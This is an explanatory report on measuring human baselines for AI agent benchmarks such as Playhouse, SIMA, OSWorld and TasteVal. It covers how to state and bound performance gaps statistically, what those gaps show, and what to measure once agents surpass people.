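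Even a few experts can show whether the tasks are possible, whether the instructions make sense, and whether the scoring accepts good work. If a skilled person fails a task, the test may be at fault. DeepMind's team learned a lot about its judges by looking at why people had failed, and it would have learned much of this from a dozen attempts.

A small human reference is also enough when the difference between experts and models is very large. Epoch AI has AI systems play *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game, 10 or 30 times in a row. Its expert human baseline is 20 points out of 21, and the three models in one of its charts (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) all stayed far below that. The baseline shows that a nearly perfect score is achievable, so the models' low scores can't be due to an impossible test. It doesn't measure how well most people would do. Epoch AI expects the models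 would beat many inexperienced people on a first attempt, but testing this guess would require a group of beginners.

On balance, a small expert reference is better than none, as long as the team presents it as a check on the test and not as evidence that the agent has matched or overtaken experts. If one expert solves all ten tasks, the 95% interval for that expert's success rate still extends down to 69%, and the result doesn't show how other experts would do. A team that wants to claim parity should start with about ten experts and plan for more if the scores are close.

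### References borrowed from other studies

The cheapest way to get a human baseline is to reuse one that someone else has measured. The comparison is only reliable if the two tests are closely matched, and published reports often leave out the details needed to check this. If a report doesn't mention a time limit, for example, anyone who reuses its baseline has to guess how long people had to answer each question.

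A human reference score can go out of date even within one laboratory. Players scored 60% in 2024 on a special set of tasks in a single game, but DeepMind's team has since made its automatic scoring stricter and added many new tasks. A new SIMA agent would face a different test, so comparing its score with that 60% would be misleading. The team avoided this problem by collecting new human scores for SIMA 2.

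McCaslin and colleagues require a report to include the details of its human baseline even when another group measured it. Anyone who reuses a baseline therefore has to look up who the participants were, what they could use and how long they had. If the original study omits these details, that is a good reason not to use its baseline.

A team can also test a borrowed reference by having a few new people take the current version of the test. Suppose the published figure for experts is 85%, but five new people with similar experience average 70% on 40 tasks each. If experts' true success rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the new average has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 15-point difference is probably not due to chance. Either the new people are less skilled or the test has become harder, and the team should stop using the 85% figure until it knows which.

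## What a gap to expert performance shows

DeepMind's 2022 agent succeeded in 89% of its live Playhouse interactions, and people in the same role succeeded in about 96%. The gap can seem small if a team reports it as a difference of about 7 percentage points, or large if the team reports that the agent failed almost three times as often as people did.

### Three ways to state a gap

The agent's success rate was 7 percentage points below the human success rate, or 93% of it. The agent's failure rate was 11%, which is 2.75 times the human failure rate of 4%.

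The human success rate of 96% is inferred by dividing the agent's 89% success rate by its share of human success. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives that share as 93% in two places and 92% in two others. A share of 92.5% could round to either and would put the human rate at 96.2%. The discrepancy matters most for the failure rates. A share of 93% implies that people failed 4.3% of the time and the agent failed 2.6 times as often, while a share of 92% implies that people failed 3.3% of the time and the agent 3.4 times as often.

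The figures for the previous agent are harder to reconcile. The abstract of *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* reports a 75% success rate, but the results section reports a success rate of "over 70%", or 75% of the human rate. Both figures could be 75% only if people almost never failed, so the abstract probably mislabels the share of human success as the success rate. If people also succeeded 96% of the time in that study, the agent's success rate was about 72%.

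The next table adds two comparisons from video games: the first SIMA agent in *No Man's Sky* and the launch figures for SIMA 2.

| Comparison | Agent | People | Gap in points | Share of human success | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playhouse, 2021 | about 72% | about 96% | 24 | 75% | 7 |
| Playhouse, 2022 | 89% | about 96% | 7 | 93% | 2.8 |
| *No Man's Sky*, 2024 | 34% | 60% | 26 | 57% | 1.7 |
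| SIMA 2, 2025 | 65% | 71% | 6 | 92% | 1.2 |

SIMA 2 and the 2022 Playhouse agent trail people by almost the same number of points and reach almost the same share of the human success rate. But people failed 29% of the time in the video games, so SIMA 2 failed only slightly more often than they did.

The gap in percentage points is the number of extra failures a user can expect in 100 requests. The ratio of failure rates matters more when people rarely fail and a job takes many requests. If a job consists of ten independent requests that must all succeed, an agent with an 89% success rate completes 31% of such jobs, while a person with a 96% success rate completes 66%.

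Judges' mistakes affect the three measures differently. Suppose judges wrongly fail 2% of successes, whoever achieved them, and never pass a failure. Both success rates are too low by the same factor, so the share of human success is still correct. But the true success rates would be 90.8% for the agent and 98.0% for people, so the agent would fail 4.5 times as often. If judges instead pass some failures but never fail a success, the ratio of failure rates is correct and the share is too high. If a team publishes both success rates, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

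### The error bar on a ratio

The human success rate has a random error too, and a ratio combines it with the agent's. Let $R$ be the agent's success rate $p_A$ divided by the human rate $p_H$. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the logarithm of $R$ is approximately

$$\sqrt{\left(\frac{\text{SE}_A}{p_A}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\text{SE}_H}{p_H}\right)^2}.$$

Suppose the agent's success rate of 89% and the human rate of 96% each have a standard error of 2 percentage points. Their ratio is 0.927, and the formula gives a standard error of √(0.0225² + 0.0208²), or 0.031, for its logarithm. The logarithm is −0.076, so its 95% interval runs from −0.136 to −0.016. Converted back, the interval for the agent's success rate is 87% to 98% of the human rate. The 7-point gap between the rates has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 12.5 points.

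The ratio of failure rates is much less certain, because an error of 2 points is half of the human failure rate. The logarithmic approximation works badly when the error is that large. Fieller's method, which avoids the approximation, gives an interval from 1.2 to about 140. The agent probably fails more often than people, but the data are too imprecise to show how many times more often. The team needs many more human attempts to narrow the interval, because its width depends mostly on the uncertainty in the human failure rate.

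Having the same setters test both the agent and the people also makes the comparison more precise, because a demanding setter lowers both success rates. If the errors in the two rates had a correlation of 0.5, the interval for the agent's success rate as a share of the human rate would narrow to 89–97%.

### What else can create or hide a gap

An agent can score below people or match them for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Time limits, the strictness of the judges and how much people have practiced with the controls can all widen or narrow the gap.

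The mix of tasks can change the size of a gap even when nobody's ability changes. Suppose people succeed 96% of the time on both questions and instructions, while an agent succeeds on 95% of questions and 80% of instructions. With equal numbers of each, the gap is 8.5 points. It falls to 4 points if 80% of the requests are questions and rises to 13 if 80% are instructions. The mix would have affected measured progress in the Playhouse too, because training with human feedback improved the agent's movement much more than its answers.

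An agent and people can also have similar scores but fail different requests. Suppose the agent fails 11 of 100 requests and people fail 4. If the agent fails all 4 of the requests that people fail, there are 7 that only the agent fails. If the failures don't overlap, there are 11 that only the agent fails and 4 that only people fail. The gap is 7 points in both cases, but in the second case the agent has more to learn from people, who could also learn from how it handled the 4 requests they failed. Publishing results for each request would show which case applies.

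### Finding where the gap is

A breakdown by skill is often more useful than the total. *SIMA 2* compares the agent with experienced players in eight of its task categories: interaction, navigation, menu use, tool use, construction, object management, resource gathering and combat. The agent had nearly caught up in interaction and object management but was still well behind in resource gathering and combat. A team improving the agent should therefore start with those last two skills. The gap in combat is harder to interpret, though, because players did much better at it without the time limits.

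Gaps for individual skills are noisy, though. Suppose an agent with a 65% success rate and a group of people with a 71% success rate make 160 attempts each, spread evenly over eight skills. The standard error of the gap is about 5 points overall and 15 points for each skill. Even if the true gap were the same for every skill, the widest of the eight measured gaps would exceed the average by about 21 points. A team should repeat the test for a skill with an unusually wide gap before it reorganizes its research around the result.

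Low scores in a category also don't prove that the agent lacks the skill being tested. In one task from *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks by the research group XLANG Lab, the agent has to file an expense claim, and an email that changes the claim may arrive while it is working. An agent that has already entered the wrong amount fails the task, but not because of the email. The researchers therefore checked whether each agent had dealt with a challenge, failed because of it, or never reached it.

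The researchers still draw strong conclusions from some small categories. On the six tasks in which the agent should ask the user a question, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the available points and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%. The researchers treat this as a difference between the models' abilities, but it amounts to only about half the points for one task.

### What a gap supports

If experts have shown that they can do the tasks, an agent's lower score is evidence that it can improve on those tasks. A low human score is much weaker evidence of a limit on performance, because the people may have lacked practice or time.

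A gap between a model and human experts doesn't show what caused it, and the cause may lie outside the model. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to build AI agents for businesses. GPT-5.5 scored 11.9% with the researchers' own software for running the models and 33.3% with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Codex wasn't subject to the same limits on time and computation, so the choice of software may not account for the whole difference. But if the 11.9% score had been compared with human experts' scores, much of the gap would have come from the setup.

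A gap to expert performance also doesn't measure how useful an agent is. An agent that fails more often than an expert can still be worth using if it is cheap to run and its mistakes are easy to spot. An agent that matches experts on short tasks may be little help with long ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a set of mostly short computer tasks. On *OSWORLD 2.0*, where the median task would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours, it completed 20.6%.

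The size of a gap is also a poor guide to how much research is needed to close it. When *OSWorld* (2024) introduced the original version of the short tasks, people succeeded 72.36% of the time and the best agent 12.24%. Two years later, several models had closed that 60-point gap and passed the human figure. A gap of 5 points could last longer if it came from a few problems that nobody knew how to solve.

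Partial scores can make the remaining work look smaller than it is. In the best run that *OSWORLD 2.0* reports, Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% of the available points but completed only about a fifth of the tasks. Using more computation mostly raised partial scores. The agents often did much of the work and then missed a constraint or failed to check the result.

### An agent that built better towers than people

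The 2022 Playhouse paper also describes an agent that, after two rounds of training on human feedback, scored higher than people on a set of replayed tower-building scenarios. DeepMind's team focused on this one kind of request, though setters could specify the objects or the location. In the first round, people marked progress and setbacks in 55,000 episodes, and the team used these marks to train a new agent. The second round repeated the process with 66,000 episodes in which setters worked with that improved agent.

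The result shows that an agent can learn to do better than the people it originally imitated, but not that this agent was better than a skilled tower builder. The paper's conclusion compares the agent with "average human performance" and describes the tests as narrow. The agent had also trained on feedback from 121,000 tower-building episodes, whereas the people probably had no comparable practice.

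### Research decisions in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI systems plan research compared with human experts. It gave 20 language models and 24 experts eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The person or model decided which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent ran them. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one graphics processor.

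The experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had research experience directly related to their problem. They were paid to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the reference.

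The main measure, the compute multiplier, compares how much computation the model and the experts need to reach the same score. If the best expert reaches a score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the multiplier is 2. A second measure compares the final scores, counting a deliberately weak solution as 0 and the best expert's solution as 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
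|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |

Opus 5.5 therefore reached the experts' level with less than half the computation, but its final results were only 14% better. Both can be true because returns diminish late in an attempt, when a small improvement takes many hours of experiments, so a small lead in score corresponds to a large saving in time. If the score rose as a power of the computation, these figures would mean that doubling the computation improved the score by about 11%.

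The choice of measure affects the apparent speed of progress even more. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. Forecasts based on these two measures would therefore differ greatly.

The researchers compared a model's average over six attempts with the best of about three experts, so Opus 5.5's result is more impressive than a win over the average expert would be. But two or three people per problem are too few to establish the limit of human ability, and the experts' results varied widely.

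Jaffe and Sherburn hold the experts' results fixed when they calculate the intervals, but they resample the problems. An expert's good or bad luck differs from one problem to the next, so the intervals already reflect much of it. They can't reflect anything that lowered or raised the experts' results on every problem, such as trouble with an unfamiliar setup.

A monitoring program rejected proposals that were incomplete or broke the rules, 5.6 per attempt from the experts and 0.5 from Opus 5.5. Most of the experts' rejected proposals were too vague. The experts' rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten hours of computation, so they were still learning how to use the system. Rejections didn't use up any of the 40 hours, which limited their effect, but more practice might have raised the human reference somewhat.

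The strongest experts were also better than the models at telling real improvements from noise. They measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. A model that starts doing this could improve further, so a model that scores above the human reference can still learn from people.

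The result also depends on having a clear measure of success. When the researchers hid the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, this drop could be due to chance. No experts attempted the same version, so people might have done worse too. The main test also leaves out choosing which problem to study, which is a large part of research.

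Opus 4.8's final score of 1.01 is close to the experts' level, but its interval, from 20% worse to 37% better, is too wide to show parity. A team that wants to claim parity should decide in advance how large a shortfall it would accept and show that the interval excludes anything larger. If an agent and experts both succeed 90% of the time, showing that the agent is at most 3 percentage points worse takes about 1,200 independent attempts on each side.

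### Computer tasks on which agents have passed people

By June 2026, leading models scored well above the human score of 72.36% from the original OSWorld. R&D World (2026) compiled scores from developers' documents, including 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, listed Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2%. The leaderboard gives Fable 5's standard deviation as 0.0, but a single run, like the one behind this score, isn't enough to estimate a standard deviation.

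The 72.36% success rate comes from computer science students with basic software skills who hadn't used these programs or seen the tasks before. The published percentages match 267 successes in 369 attempts, so each task was apparently attempted once. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 68% to 77%. Differences between students would widen it, but probably not enough to reach 86%.

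The bigger problem is that the tasks have changed. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld*, a review of the benchmark, an update in July 2025 changed most of them, and later edits changed another 10% of the instructions. Some of the original tasks may have been needlessly hard or impossible. If 10% had been impossible and the update had fixed them all, the same students would have scored about 80%, and Fable 5's lead would be 6 points instead of 14.

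Agents can also do some tasks in ways that few of the students would have tried. They can do about 15% by typing commands, without using the graphical programs at all, and another 30% by relying heavily on Python scripts. These are perfectly good ways to do the work, but they make the score a less direct measure of skill with ordinary software.

The leading models very probably do better on these tasks than students who are new to the software. Whether they do better than someone who edits spreadsheets every day is unknown, because that comparison would need new human scores. Epoch AI concludes that a top score means a model can handle simple, realistic tasks on Linux with popular free programs. That ability is useful, but an office worker's job requires much more.

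### What to measure after an agent passes people

Once an agent outperforms its human reference, further gains on the same test provide little evidence of how it compares with better-qualified people. A team then has to find stronger experts, set harder tasks, or measure something other than success.

Stronger experts are the natural choice when the old reference came from beginners. For OSWorld, a team could recruit people who use each program at work and have them attempt the current tasks. The students took a median of under two minutes per task, so this would cost far less than TasteVal, where one expert attempt cost $9,123 on average. But if the first group already succeeded nearly every time, as people did in the live Playhouse evaluation, better experts can hardly score higher.

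Harder tasks again leave agents room to improve. *OSWORLD 2.0* has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a person about 48 times as long as in the original. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, but none of the models shown finished any that took more than 163 minutes. Steel.dev lists higher completion rates for later models, with 31.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 32.0% for Muse Spark 1.3, but different groups ran these tests with different software, and at least one used a later version of the tasks.

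Harder tasks also need a new measurement of human performance, which may be lower than people expect. According to Epoch AI, an agent completes an *OSWORLD 2.0* task only if it passes every checkpoint, and a task has about 27 on average. Someone who passed each checkpoint 97% of the time, independently, would complete only 44% of the tasks. The tasks can be done, since two people worked through every task during quality checks and the researchers removed those that remained infeasible. But these checks don't establish how often a skilled person would complete a task on the first attempt.

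Another approach, used in TasteVal, is to set tasks whose scores have no practical maximum. A model can then outscore the best expert and still be distinguished from a stronger model.

Live evaluations can easily measure speed too. DeepMind timed each Playhouse interaction and found that training with human feedback made the agent faster as well as more successful. For computer tasks, *OSWorld-Human* (2025) provides human action sequences for all 369 tasks in the original OSWorld benchmark, so a team can check whether an agent takes unnecessary steps. In that study, planning and reflection took up 75–94% of the agents' time.

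Cost comparisons should include failed attempts. In the *OSWORLD 2.0* study, the best run of Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task. It completed 20.6% of the tasks, so each completed task cost about $350. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $25.50 per task, or roughly $196 per completed task. A person paid $50 an hour would cost $80 for a task of median length. The agents' real costs would be higher still, because someone has to check which attempts failed. In TasteVal, by contrast, an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, about a thirtieth of the cost of an expert's attempt.

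Consistency matters when people need to rely on every result. Srivastava and colleagues had each model build an agent three times and used the lowest of the three scores on each test case. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of these lowest scores, 59.1%. Three builds that each passed 80% of the cases would score 80% if they all passed the same cases, but only 51% if their results were independent. A single unusable build also reduces the score for a whole task to zero, so three builds give only a rough estimate of a model's consistency.

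A fair human comparison would use the same rule. But if three different experts each attempt a task, their lowest score partly reflects differences in their skill. To measure one expert's consistency, a team would need several similar tasks that the expert hasn't seen before.
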